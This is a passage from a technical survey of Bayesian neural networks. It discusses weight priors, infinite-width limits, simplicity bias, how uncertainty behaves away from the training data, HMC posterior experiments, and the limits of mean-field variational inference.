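The kernel of a Gaussian process measures the similarity between inputs, which determines how much an observation at one input changes the prediction at another. In the infinite-width limit, the architecture and the prior variances fix the kernel, so the training outputs can't change it.

A finite network is more flexible than its infinite-width limit because it can adapt its hidden features to the data, which is called representation learning. If the output depends on only one of ten input variables, the posterior can favour large weights on that variable and small ones on the others, so that two inputs that differ only in irrelevant variables have similar hidden features. In a very wide network, each unit contributes so little that a tiny shift in each is enough to fit the data, and the kernel, which is the average over units, barely changes. *Wide Bayesian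 neural networks have a simple weight posterior* (Hron, Novak and colleagues, 2022) gives a change of variables after which the posterior over the weights approaches the prior as the layers widen.

This has a direct consequence for error bars. In Gaussian process regression with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the function at a new input $x^*$ is

$$k(x^*,x^*) - k_*^\top\,(K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}\,k_*,$$

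where $K$ contains the kernel values between training inputs and $k_*$ those between the training inputs and $x^*$. The training outputs do not appear. Two datasets with the same inputs, one with smooth outputs and one with wildly jumping outputs, give identical epistemic uncertainty, unless the modeller uses the outputs to re-estimate the kernel or the noise.

MacKay asked whether the field had discarded something valuable, since the infinite-width limit removes abilities for which people choose neural networks. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, raise the same objection to treating infinite networks as drop-in replacements for finite ones. Pleiss and Cunningham, in *The Limitations of Large Width in Neural Networks*, point out that any harm from widening ordinary networks is hard to measure because they also gain representational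 power, which can mask it. Fortuin mentions letting only some of the layers become infinitely wide as a partial remedy.

### Heavy tails in deep networks

The infinite-width limit also doesn't show how depth affects the tails of the prior. Given the values of the last hidden layer, the output of a finite network is Gaussian, but its variance depends on those values and so differs from draw to draw. The prior on the output is therefore a mixture of Gaussians with different variances, which has heavier tails than a single Gaussian. Each further layer adds another random factor to the variance.

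For ReLU networks without biases, we can calculate the effect exactly. Let $q_\ell$ be the variance of the inputs to the next layer, given the units in layer $\ell$. It is proportional to the average of $\phi(z_j)^2$ over $n$ independent units. For a standard Gaussian $z$, the quantity $\phi(z)^2$ has mean 1/2 and variance 5/4, so passing through one layer multiplies the ratio $\mathbb{E}[q^2]/\mathbb{E}[q]^2$ by $1 + 5/n$. The kurtosis, a standard measure of tail weight that equals 3 for a Gaussian, is therefore

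$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[f^4]}{\mathbb{E}[f^2]^2} = 3\left(1 + \frac{5}{n}\right)^{L}$$

for $L$ hidden layers of $n$ units. The weight variance cancels, so rescaling the prior has no effect on it.

| Hidden layers | Kurtosis with 50 units per layer | Kurtosis with 1,000 units per layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.30 | 3.02 |
| 4 | 4.39 | 3.06 |
| 20 | 20.2 | 3.31 |

How far the prior over functions departs from a Gaussian process depends on the network's depth relative to its width. With four layers of 50 units, the departure is mild, and the output distribution has tails about as heavy as those of a Student-t distribution with eight degrees of freedom. With twenty such layers, a few rare draws with enormous outputs account for much of the variance, and most draws are far smaller than one would expect from the standard deviation.

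Mariia Vladimirova and colleagues proved a general result for Gaussian weight priors, which Fortuin summarizes as activations becoming more heavy-tailed with depth. So putting a Gaussian prior on every weight doesn't give a Gaussian prior on the function, except in networks much wider than they are deep.

### A prior predictive check on images

For classification, the function's outputs go through a softmax, so problems of scale look different. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) ran a prior predictive check on a ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network, using the CIFAR-10 training images and a standard Gaussian prior on every weight. For each draw of the weights, they averaged the predicted class probabilities over all the training images.

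Each network drawn from the prior put most of its probability on the same few classes for practically every image, whereas plausible predictions would average about 10% per class over the dataset. One sampled network might label nearly all the images as frogs and ships, another as trucks. When Wenzel and colleagues averaged the predictions of 100 draws, the result was close to uniform. They concluded that the standard Gaussian was a poor prior for this network. A Gaussian prior with He scaling gave similar results.

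The earlier calculation suggests how this can happen, at least in a fully connected network. Depth pushes the correlation between outputs at different inputs towards 1, so each class score is a large random constant plus a small part that depends on the image. If two classes have constants 5 and 0, the softmax gives the first class about 99.3% whatever the image.

Wilson and Izmailov reproduced the pattern with a weight variance of 10 and attributed it to the scale of the prior. Large scores saturate the softmax, and smaller weights avoid this. For example, the softmax turns scores of 5 and 0 into a probability of 99.3% for the first class, but dividing both scores by ten lowers that probability to 62%. With a standard deviation of 0.24 per weight, which corresponds to a common weight decay setting, they found that sampled functions spread their predictions reasonably across classes. They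 also showed that the posterior corrects the scale after a modest number of training images, even when the prior is poorly scaled.

I would not put much weight on another part of the reply, which is that the average over draws is completely reasonable.

A prior that treats the ten classes alike gives each class an average probability of exactly 10%, by symmetry, no matter how badly individual draws behave. The scale of the weights may not fully explain the bad draws, since Wenzel and colleagues still saw predictions concentrated on a few classes with He scaling, which already shrinks the weights.

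Both sides would probably agree with Wilson and Izmailov that data soon correct a wrong prior scale, but that the prior covariance between outputs at different inputs keeps its influence even in very large datasets. They drew random weights for LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, and computed the correlation between its scores for pairs of handwritten digits. Two images of the same digit had a higher correlation than images of different digits at every weight scale they tried. The network's outputs therefore roughly reflect which images are alike even before training, although nobody put this similarity into the prior on the weights.

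### The dispute over vague weight priors

Researchers have argued publicly about whether that is enough to make the prior informative. Carles Gelada claimed on Twitter that Bayesian neural networks make no sense, and Andrew Gordon Wilson replied, defending them. Gelada and Buckman then set out the case against them in a blog post, *A Sober Look at Bayesian Neural Networks*.

They consider classification without noise. Let $f^*$ be the true function and $q(f)$ the prior over functions. The likelihood of a dataset $D$ is 1 for functions that fit it perfectly and 0 for all others. The argument needs a function that fits $D$ but generalizes badly. Zhang and colleagues (2017) showed that ordinary networks can fit image datasets perfectly even when the labels are random, so one can train a network to fit $D$ together with some wrongly labelled examples. The resulting function $f_\theta$ is perfect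 on $D$ and wrong at the added points.

Gelada and Buckman call a prior generalization-agnostic if $q(f^*) \approx q(f_\theta)$. Under such a prior,

$$q(f^* \mid D) = \frac{q(f^*)}{q(D)} \approx \frac{q(f_\theta)}{q(D)} = q(f_\theta \mid D).$$

The two functions fit the data equally well but disagree at some new input $x$. Gelada and Buckman conclude that no dataset, however large, reduces the uncertainty there.

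The equation is correct, but the conclusion needs more than one pair of functions. A prediction at $x$ adds up the probability of every function that fits the data:

$$q(y \mid x, D) = \frac{\sum_{f \text{ fits } D,\; f(x) = y} q(f)}{\sum_{f \text{ fits } D} q(f)} = \frac{q\big(D \cup \{(x,y)\}\big)}{q(D)}.$$

Even if $f^*$ and $f_\theta$ have equal prior probability, the functions that agree with $f^*$ at $x$ could together be a thousand times as probable as the rest. With binary labels, the prediction at $x$ must be 50/50 if every function that fits $D$ can be paired with an equally probable one that differs only at $x$. A uniform prior over all possible labellings meets this condition, so under that prior each unseen label remains 50/50 after any amount of data.

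Wilson (2020), in *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning*, agrees that a vague prior placed directly on functions would be disastrous. For a Gaussian process, it would amount to white noise. But Wilson argues that Bayesian neural networks have a vague prior on weights, which becomes a structured prior on functions when the architecture is structured, as in a convolutional network. So the two sides accept the same principle but disagree about how networks with random weights distribute probability over functions.

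Gelada and Buckman gave two reasons to think that the distribution is agnostic. A Gaussian density is smooth, so nearby weight settings have similar density, and training moves the weights only slightly from their starting point, whether the labels are right or wrong. They called this part of the post pure speculation. The reasoning is weak in high dimensions. With a million standard Gaussian weights, increasing the length of the weight vector from 1,000 to 1,010 lowers the density by a factor of about $e^{10{,}000}$. Also, the density at one weight setting is not the probability of a function.

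Fitting random labels is also limited evidence against a prior, because it shows that the prior gives some probability to functions that generalize badly, but not how much. The prior can still give most of its probability to more sensible functions. Wilson and Izmailov illustrate this with a Gaussian process whose kernel favours smooth functions. It fitted CIFAR-10 images with random labels perfectly, then scored 10.4% on test images, which is about chance level. With the true labels, the same model scored 54.3%.

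They then estimated the marginal likelihood $q(D)$ as they replaced more and more of the labels with random ones. It fell steadily for both the Gaussian process and a convolutional Bayesian network. By the formula for $q(y \mid x, D)$, the marginal likelihood of a dataset is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to each label after seeing the previous ones. A higher value for true labels therefore means that, on average, the model predicts true labels better than random ones, which a model with an agnostic prior could not do. However, the estimates rely on rough approximations, including the Laplace approximation for the network.

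Wilson argues in the note that under a vague prior each weight setting counts according to its likelihood alone, so the average does not depend on the parametrization. But this independence holds only if the modeller transforms the prior along with the weights. For example, a flat prior on the steepness of a tanh unit gives a different average from a flat prior on its width.

### Random networks and simple functions

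Random weights can make some functions far more probable than others, even in a single unit. Suppose a unit takes seven yes/no inputs, coded as 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if their weighted sum is positive and 0 otherwise. There are 128 possible inputs, so there are $2^{128}$, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$, functions from those inputs to 0 or 1. The unit outputs 0 for every input exactly when none of the seven weights is positive, which happens with probability 1/128, compared with about $3 \times 10^{-39}$ under a uniform distribution over all functions. The probability is 1/128 for any independent, continuous prior on the weights that is symmetric about zero, whatever its width.

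Larger networks behave similarly. A 2019 paper by Valle-Pérez and colleagues, as summarized in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026), found that the probability of a function under random weights varies by orders of magnitude and falls roughly exponentially with the length of its shortest description. Mingard and colleagues (2025) found the same preference for simple functions when they studied Boolean functions in fully connected ReLU networks. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) reports that this prior hardly changed with the distribution from which they drew the weights. But according to Pakman and colleagues, the Mingard study also found that pushing networks into a "chaotic" regime weakened the bias and made them generalize worse.

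These results concern the prior, but Pakman and colleagues studied the posterior, using networks of 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either −1 or 1. They estimated how many of the weight settings that fit all the training images reach each level of test accuracy. A random choice among all the settings that fit is an exact posterior sample under a uniform prior and a likelihood that rules out any training error. The table compares the test accuracy of a typical sample from their smallest network with that of the same network trained by gradient descent.

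| Training images | Digits: typical sample | Digits: gradient descent | Clothing: typical sample | Clothing: gradient descent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Both datasets have ten classes, so an agnostic prior would leave every entry in the sample columns at about 10%. The entries are higher, so the strong form of Gelada and Buckman's claim is false for these networks. They also suggested that the true posterior is useless and that Bayesian networks might work only because the approximations are far from it, but this experiment uses no such approximation. Gradient descent still does better in every row, so the prior alone does not fully explain why trained networks generalize, particularly with little data.

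Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, studied networks with ordinary continuous weights. They estimated how much probability the Gaussian used for initialization gives to the region around a trained network in which its behaviour barely changes. They compared a normally trained image classifier of 3.4 million weights with a "poisoned" one, trained to fit its training data but do badly on a separate set of images. By the end of training, the region around the poisoned network had less probability. This is close to a direct comparison between $q(f^*)$ and $q(f_\theta)$, and they come out unequal. However, it covers only one region around each network, while a function's full probability includes every region that produces it. Scherlis and Belrose also say they do not know how close their estimates are to the truth.

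There is now a theorem as well. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a ReLU network of width $W$ and depth $D$ whose weights come from a uniform distribution on a bounded interval, conditioned on fitting $n$ training examples to within a small tolerance. Suppose that a much smaller network, of width $w$ and depth $d$, also explains the data. Then with high probability the sampled network is wrong by more than the tolerance on a fraction of new inputs of at most about

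$$\frac{w\,d\,W\,D}{n},$$

up to constants and logarithms. The proof uses the redundancy of large networks. A small network fits inside a large one in a great many ways, because the spare weights can vary without affecting the output much, so functions that a small network can compute take up far more of the weight space. With $w = 10$, $d = 2$, $W = 1{,}000$ and $D = 10$, the product is 200,000, while the large network has about nine million weights.

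If an adversary alters $m$ of the labels, the result still holds, with a bound of roughly $W(wD + m)d/n$. This is helpful when $m$ is small, but because $m$ is multiplied by $W$, even a small constant share of wrong labels can push the bound above 1 for a wide network, making it uninformative.

The theorem depends on the premise that a small network explains the data. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain why such a premise matters in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. Classical learning theory proves that choosing from a simple class of models keeps the gap between training and test error small, but no comparable theorem shows that an individual model generalizes because it is simple. They argue that explanations based on the simplicity of single models therefore rest on a substantial assumption about the world, presented as a familiar principle. Madhow and Wang state that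 assumption openly. Wilson's structured prior needs it too, since a preference for simple functions helps only on problems where simple functions are right.

### Simplicity and confidence

Nearly all this evidence is about accuracy, and a prior can give accurate predictions but poor uncertainty estimates. Suppose that in each of 1,000 problems, two functions fit the training data equally well but disagree at a new input, and the simpler function is right in 900 of them. A calibrated model would predict the simpler function's answer with 90% confidence. A model whose prior makes the simpler function a hundred million times more probable than the other would predict the same answer with 99.999999% confidence and still be wrong in 100 cases. Both models are 90% accurate, so measuring accuracy would not reveal the second model's overconfidence.

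Predictive uncertainty therefore depends on which functions the prior prefers and how strongly, and in neural networks the preferences are extremely strong. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, Scherlis and Belrose estimate that the chance of drawing an equivalent network from the initialization distribution is about one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$. If two networks that fit the data equally well differed by one percent in that exponent, the odds between them would be $10^{3{,}600{,}000}$ to one. Few modellers who believe that simple explanations are usually better would bet at such odds. Adding up all the regions of weight space that produce the same function might reduce these odds, but no one has shown by how much.

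The exact posterior's confidence is hard to determine. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* (2025) notes that the Laplace approximation represents a single peak of the posterior and variational methods usually capture a few at most, so both risk understating the uncertainty. The paper instead restricts the inner-layer weights to a discrete set of values, which makes the predictive distribution accessible without exhaustive sampling.

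The experiment by Pakman and colleagues comes closest to sampling a true posterior, but it measures the accuracy of only one network at a time. After 600 digits, a typical sample gets a quarter of the test images wrong. If different samples fail on different images, their average will be uncertain about the hard images, and the epistemic term will be large. If they all make the same mistakes, the average will be confidently wrong, and the epistemic term will be close to zero. The accuracy of a single sample is 75% in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

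## How the prior sets uncertainty away from the training data

Posterior samples agree at a new input when the training data have fixed the combinations of weights that affect the prediction there. Along combinations that the data don't constrain, the posterior keeps the spread of the prior, so the samples disagree as much as the prior allows. A linear model shows this clearly because its posterior has an exact formula.

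### Directions the data do not constrain

Take a linear regression with several inputs, noise variance $\sigma^2$ and a Gaussian prior with variance $s^2$ on each weight. The matrix $\sum_n x_n x_n^\top$, summed over the training inputs, has perpendicular eigenvectors $e_i$. The eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the sum of the squared components of the training inputs along $e_i$. Along that direction, the weights have posterior variance

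$$v_i = \frac{1}{\lambda_i/\sigma^2 + 1/s^2},$$

and the variance of the function at a new input $x^*$ is $\sum_i (e_i^\top x^*)^2\, v_i$.

Suppose $\sigma$ and $s$ are both 1 and there are 1,000 training examples. If the inputs have a typical size of 1 along some direction, $\lambda$ is 1,000 and the posterior variance is 0.001. If their typical size is 0.01, $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the posterior variance is 0.91, which is close to the prior variance of 1. If every input is zero along the direction, the posterior equals the prior, as it did for the unconstrained weight in the two-weight model.

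*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson et al., 2021) proves a version of this for the first layer of a neural network. The simplest case is MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in which the corner pixels are black (zero) in every image. The network multiplies the weights attached to these pixels by zero, so the likelihood does not depend on them. If the prior also makes such a weight independent of the others, the posterior splits into a part for this weight and a part for the rest, and the part for this weight is exactly its prior.

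Some combinations of weights can keep their prior distribution even when no input is always zero. Suppose two inputs are shares that always add up to 1. Adding $t$ to both of a unit's weights and subtracting $t$ from its bias changes the unit's input by $t(x_1 + x_2) - t = 0$, so the likelihood is the same for every $t$. Any fixed linear relation among the inputs leaves one such combination of weights per unit with its prior distribution. When Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues projected posterior samples of first-layer weights onto the directions in which MNIST images hardly vary, the spread matched the prior almost exactly. The same happens in convolutional layers when a linear relation holds within every small patch of the images.

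### Distance from the data

For very wide networks, the Gaussian process formula for the variance gives the error bar directly. With a single training input $x$, it reduces to

$$k(x^*,x^*)\left[1 - \rho^2\,\frac{k(x,x)}{k(x,x)+\sigma^2}\right],$$

where $\rho$ is the prior correlation between the function's values at $x^*$ and $x$. As in the general formula, the observed output does not appear. The error bar depends on how uncertain the function was at $x^*$ under the prior, and on how strongly the prior correlates that value with the one at $x$.

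Whether uncertainty rises with distance from the data depends on the prior. It rises under the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, $s^2\exp(-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/2l^2)$, because the prior variance is the same everywhere and the correlation falls close to zero over a few multiples of the length $l$. It does not always rise under the ReLU kernel. For example, suppose a very wide ReLU network has one input, one hidden layer, standard Gaussian priors on the incoming weights and biases, and a prior variance of $2/M$ on each of the $M$ outgoing weights. Its prior variance at $x$ is $1 + x^2$. The table shows both kernels after one observation at $x = 5$ with noise variance 1. The RBF kernel has length 1 and the same prior variance as the network at $x = 5$.

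| Input | Network: prior standard deviation | Network: posterior standard deviation | RBF kernel: posterior standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 (the observation) | 5.10 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 5.10 |
| −5 | 5.10 | 5.10 | 5.10 |
| 10 | 10.05 | 2.16 | 5.10 |
| 50 | 50.01 | 12.84 | 5.10 |

The network is less uncertain at $x = 0$ than at $x = 5$, the point it has observed. This is mostly due to the prior, which already had a standard deviation of 1 at 0. More observations near $x = 5$ would make the network more certain there than at 0, but its standard deviation at 0 cannot exceed 1, wherever the data lie. The large error bar at $x = 50$ also comes from the prior, whose variance grows with the square of the input.

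D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, use this contrast to question a common application of Bayesian networks: recognizing inputs unlike the training data, known as out-of-distribution inputs. They write the posterior variance as

$$k(x^*,x^*) - \sum_i \beta_i(x^*)\, k(x^*,x_i),$$

where the coefficients $\beta_i$ depend on the inputs. With an RBF kernel, the sum resembles a density estimate, which puts a bump on each training input and adds the bumps up. The uncertainty is then roughly a constant minus the density of the training data. The argument fails for the ReLU kernel because its prior variance is not constant and its covariance does not behave like a measure of distance. When D'Angelo and Henning sampled finite networks with HMC, they found the same patterns of uncertainty at moderate widths.

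Very wide ReLU networks, each trained on 1,000 images of two handwritten digits, were much more uncertain about some test images of those digits than about some images of clothing. This compares the most uncertain digit image with the least uncertain clothing image, so it shows that the two ranges of uncertainty overlap, not that the networks are typically more uncertain about digits.

*Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe, 2021) uses a thought experiment without a neural network to show how the prior affects uncertainty away from the training data. Suppose the prior contains only two functions, which differ at every input, and one of them generates the data. After enough observations, the posterior puts all its probability on that function, so the epistemic uncertainty is zero everywhere, even far from the training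 data.

This certainty is justified if one of the two functions is the true one, and it is dangerous only if the prior excludes the true function. High uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs therefore requires a prior with many functions that agree on the training data and disagree elsewhere. The standard model does not guarantee such a prior, and it includes no distribution over inputs that could measure how familiar an input is.

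A prior that improves predictions can make it harder to detect inputs unlike the training data. D'Angelo and Henning fitted data from a periodic function with an RBF kernel and with a kernel that allows only periodic functions. The periodic kernel had about half the test error (0.014 against 0.029) and a higher marginal likelihood. But it gave confident predictions far outside the training range, because it extends the pattern indefinitely. This confidence is right if the function is known to be periodic, but it means that the predictive uncertainty can't be used to flag unfamiliar inputs.

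### Sampling the posterior of a larger network

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, applied HMC to networks of a more practical size, using 512 TPU devices, Google's machine-learning chips. One network was a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10 photographs, and the other was a CNN-LSTM, which combines convolutional and recurrent layers, for classifying IMDB film reviews as positive or negative.

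Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues set the length of each Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) trajectory from the prior's standard deviation alone, arguing that in large networks the prior mostly determines the scale of the posterior. On CIFAR-10, each sample took 70,248 gradient steps over 40,960 images, and the three chains together used as much computation as over 60 million epochs of ordinary training.

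The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on a version of its test set with 16 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five intensities.

| Method | Clean images | Corrupted images (average) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary training | 83.4% | 71.0% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% |
| Stochastic-gradient sampling (SGLD) | 89.3% | 78.8% |

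HMC had the best accuracy on clean images and the worst on corrupted ones. When the corruption was severe, even a single network trained in the ordinary way was more accurate than the HMC average.

Very small prior variances hurt performance on clean data, but over a wide range of larger variances it stayed about the same and was better than with ordinary training. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues suggest that under wide priors each sampled network is nearly certain, but their average can still be well calibrated. For example, if 70 of 100 samples give "cat" a probability near 1 and the other 30 give "dog" a probability near 1, the average is about 70% cat. Increasing the weights further cannot change this average much, because the individual probabilities are already near 0 or 1.

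The shape of the prior also had little effect. On the film reviews, accuracy was 0.866 with a Gaussian prior, 0.863 with a mixture of two Gaussians and 0.869 with a heavier-tailed logistic prior. Each figure comes from a single chain of 80 samples, so the differences are too small to rank the priors. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues conclude that the architecture affects the prior over functions more than the weight prior does.

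The test for detecting unfamiliar images used the CIFAR-10 network's confidence in its predictions to separate CIFAR-10 images from others. The score is the probability that a random CIFAR-10 image gets higher confidence than a random other image, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Unfamiliar images | HMC | Deep ensemble | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs of other classes) | 0.857 | 0.853 | 0.858 | 0.882 |
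| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.881 | 0.853 | 0.967 | 0.991 |

House numbers look nothing like CIFAR-10 photographs, and ODIN and Mahalanobis, two methods designed to detect inputs unlike the training data, separate them almost perfectly. Given one image of each kind, HMC ranks them in the wrong order about one time in eight. The Bayesian average is therefore a reasonable detector, slightly better than an ensemble, but not a very good one despite the computation it requires.

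### Whether the chains covered the posterior

The HMC results represent the true posterior only if the chains explored it properly. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues checked this with $\hat R$, which compares the variance of samples pooled from all chains with the variance within each chain. A value near 1 means the chains agree. About 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on the film reviews had an $\hat R$ below 1.1. Most individual weights also had a low $\hat R$, but for some it was very large, so the chains were sampling different distributions in weight space.

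Some of the chains' disagreement about the weights is harmless, because reordering a network's hidden units doesn't change its predictions. But chains can agree in their predictions without having visited each region of weight space in proportion to its posterior probability.

Suppose one broad region holds 90% of the posterior probability and many narrow regions share the remaining 10%. If every chain moves among the narrow regions and rarely finds the broad one, the chains can agree with each other and all be wrong. This is a serious possibility because there is evidence that simple functions occupy far more of weight space, and the broad region would probably contain the functions that generalize best. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues found no evidence of poor mixing in the predictions, but they acknowledge that no diagnostic can rule out undiscovered regions that hold most of the probability.

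If the objection is right, the accuracies and detection scores may understate how well the exact posterior performs. The exact posterior might still not beat ordinary training on corrupted images, because exact Bayesian prediction is optimal on average over functions drawn from the prior, and a real image classifier may be very unlike such a draw. The result about weights that no training image affects also holds for the exact posterior, so it doesn't depend on how well a sampler works.

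### Why corrupted images are hard

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues used that result to explain the failure. On the most heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, for example, the HMC average had 44% accuracy, compared with 69% for a single ordinarily trained network. A corrupted image can have components along directions in which the training images never varied. In each posterior sample, the first layer multiplies these components by weights that are still random draws from the prior, and the later layers process the resulting noise.

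Ordinary training avoids this problem because weight decay shrinks to zero any weight that does not improve the fit, and zero is the most probable value under the Gaussian prior. Without weight decay, the unused weights would stay at their random starting values. A deep ensemble averages networks trained with weight decay, so it avoids the problem too.

In linear regression, averaging over posterior samples would remove the noise from the mean prediction, because the random weights have mean zero. In a ReLU network it doesn't. A unit with input 1 outputs 1, but if noise with a standard deviation of 5 is added to its input, its average output is about 2.5, because the ReLU sets negative values to zero. Averaging over more posterior samples cannot correct this shift.

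Several experiments support the explanation. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues added noise to MNIST test images along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least. This reduced the accuracy of the Bayesian network, averaged over HMC samples, but not that of the ordinary network. The two were about equally robust to noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation. The Bayesian network also lost little accuracy when the digits were shifted, rotated or scaled, which mostly preserves the relations among pixels. Using a heavier-tailed Laplace prior did not solve the problem. A convolutional Bayesian network with this prior fell to chance accuracy on images with added fog or brightness, while a deep ensemble stayed above 90%.

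From a Bayesian point of view, the weight of a corner pixel really is unknown after training on MNIST. The mistake is in the independent Gaussian prior, which treats a corner pixel as just as likely to matter as one in the middle of the image. The proposed remedy changes that assumption. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, the "EmpCov" prior on the first-layer weights of each unit is

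$$w \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\; \alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the scale and $\epsilon$ is a small positive constant. Along a direction in which the inputs have variance $\sigma_i^2$, the weights have prior variance $\alpha\sigma_i^2 + \epsilon$. A direction absent from the training inputs gets only $\epsilon$, so the posterior samples nearly ignore it. The prior depends on the training inputs but not on their labels.

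With this prior, Bayesian networks became competitive with deep ensembles on MNIST and CIFAR-10, improving most on noisy images and on images from a related dataset. However, the Bayesian average still did worse than ordinary training on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast. For a convolutional network on MNIST, the new prior alone helped little, and Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues had to add a second prior that constrains the sum of the weights. The first prior also applies only to the first layer, although the same problem arises in later layers when a hidden unit outputs zero for every training example.

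The EmpCov prior keeps weights near zero on directions unseen in training, which makes the network robust if those directions contain only noise. But if they contain something important, such as an object in a part of the image that was always empty in training, the network will ignore it and its predictions may be highly confident. The periodic kernel has the same trade-off.

This should matter more for small datasets, because they leave more directions without variation. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues found that Bayesian networks can be less accurate than ordinary ones when training data are very scarce. However, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) trained networks on at most 5,000 images from MNIST or CIFAR-10 and found that Bayesian scores for detecting out-of-distribution inputs outperformed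 the corresponding scores from ordinary networks. The same random weights could help detection and harm accuracy, since both effects come from disagreement among the samples.

### Prior choice and unknown classes

A prior that hardly affects accuracy on familiar data can still have a large effect on uncertainty for unfamiliar data. D'Angelo and Henning fitted the same small network under two Gaussian priors, one with the weight variance divided by the layer width and one without. Both fitted the data well, but their uncertainties away from the data were very different.

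In *Prior choice affects ability of Bayesian neural networks to identify unknowns*, Silvestro and Andermann (2020) measured the effect on classification. They trained small ReLU networks on some classes in a dataset and tested them on the rest. They counted a false positive when a network assigned an example from an unknown class to a known class with a posterior probability above 95%. They compared four priors on each weight: uniform between −5 and 5, standard Gaussian, Cauchy truncated at ±5, and Laplace. They approximated the posterior by running a different Monte Carlo sampler for 100 million steps. The table gives the false-positive rates, with Monte Carlo dropout for comparison.

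| Dataset | Uniform | Gaussian | Cauchy | Laplace | Dropout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wines | 4.2% | 6.3% | 8.3% | 4.2% | 31.3% |
| Influenza viruses | 1.4% | 4.0% | 0.2% | below 0.1% | 33.2% |
| Simulated data | 22.8% | 15.2% | 13.3% | 14.8% | 62.6% |
| Handwritten digits | 9.8% | 4.7% | 5.7% | 6.1% | 30.3% |

On the influenza data, all four priors gave perfect accuracy on the known classes, but the Gaussian had at least 40 times as many false positives as the Laplace. No prior was best throughout, and the ranking on known classes did not predict the ranking on unknown ones. The wine results are weak evidence because the unknown class has only 48 wines and the rates correspond to two, three or four of them. The networks were tiny, with at most 20 hidden units per layer plus a bias unit, so the size of the effect may not carry over to large networks.

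Some of the false positives come from the prior over functions. Silvestro and Andermann found that under every prior, networks with randomly drawn weights favoured some virus classes over others before training. They corrected for this with a Bayes factor, which divides the odds of a class under the posterior by its odds under the prior. A posterior probability of 93% gives a Bayes factor of 53 if the class started at 20%, and 252 if it started at 5%. Requiring a factor above 150 reduced the Gaussian prior's false positives on the digits from 4.7% to 2.5%, but also reduced the share of known digits the network identified confidently from 49% to 39%.

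### How mean-field inference changes the error bar

The uncertainty estimates discussed so far come from samplers or exact formulas. Mean-field variational inference, which treats the weights as independent, can remove the uncertainty that the prior should leave in weight directions the data don't constrain.

When two inputs are equal in every training example, the data determine the sum of their weights but not the difference. The table compares the standard deviation of the function under the exact posterior and under the best mean-field approximation, for 100 observations at $x = (1, 1)$ with noise and prior variances of 1.

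| New input | Exact posterior | Mean-field approximation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1), as in training | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| (1, −1), never seen | 1.41 | 0.14 |

In the exact posterior, the two weights are strongly correlated, so each can vary a lot as long as the other compensates. An approximation that treats them as independent has to make each nearly certain to keep their sum accurate. This also makes their difference nearly certain, although the data contain no information about it.

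The approximation also overstates the uncertainty at the training input, where it doubles the predictive variance. In *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) proved that in Bayesian linear regression, if mean-field inference understates the predictive variance in some directions, it must overstate it in the directions where the training data concentrate. The common description of mean-field inference as overconfident is therefore incomplete.

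In neural networks, the best-known symptom is a lack of uncertainty between clusters of data. Foong and colleagues proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer cannot express this uncertainty under a mean-field Gaussian. Take two inputs $p$ and $q$ on opposite sides of the origin, on a line through it, and a point $r$ on that line closer to the origin than either. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}[f(r)] \leq \operatorname{Var}[f(p)] + \operatorname{Var}[f(q)].$$

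If the standard deviation is 0.1 at both clusters, it cannot exceed 0.14 at any such point between them. This bound holds for every mean-field Gaussian, so changing the prior or optimizer cannot remove it.

The reason is easiest to see with the first-layer weights fixed. With independent outgoing weights $v_j$ and output bias $c$, the variance of the output is

$$\sum_j \operatorname{Var}[v_j]\,\phi\big(a_j(x)\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}[c],$$

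where $a_j(x)$ is the input to unit $j$. Each squared term is zero on one side of some boundary and rises as a parabola on the other. A sum of such curves has no hump in the middle. Correlated outgoing weights would add covariance terms, which can be negative, and these allow a hump. For a mean-field Gaussian, randomness in the first layer contributes a second term that obeys a weaker bound. Monte Carlo dropout without dropout on the inputs has no second term, so its variance at any point between two inputs is at most the larger of the variances at the two ends.

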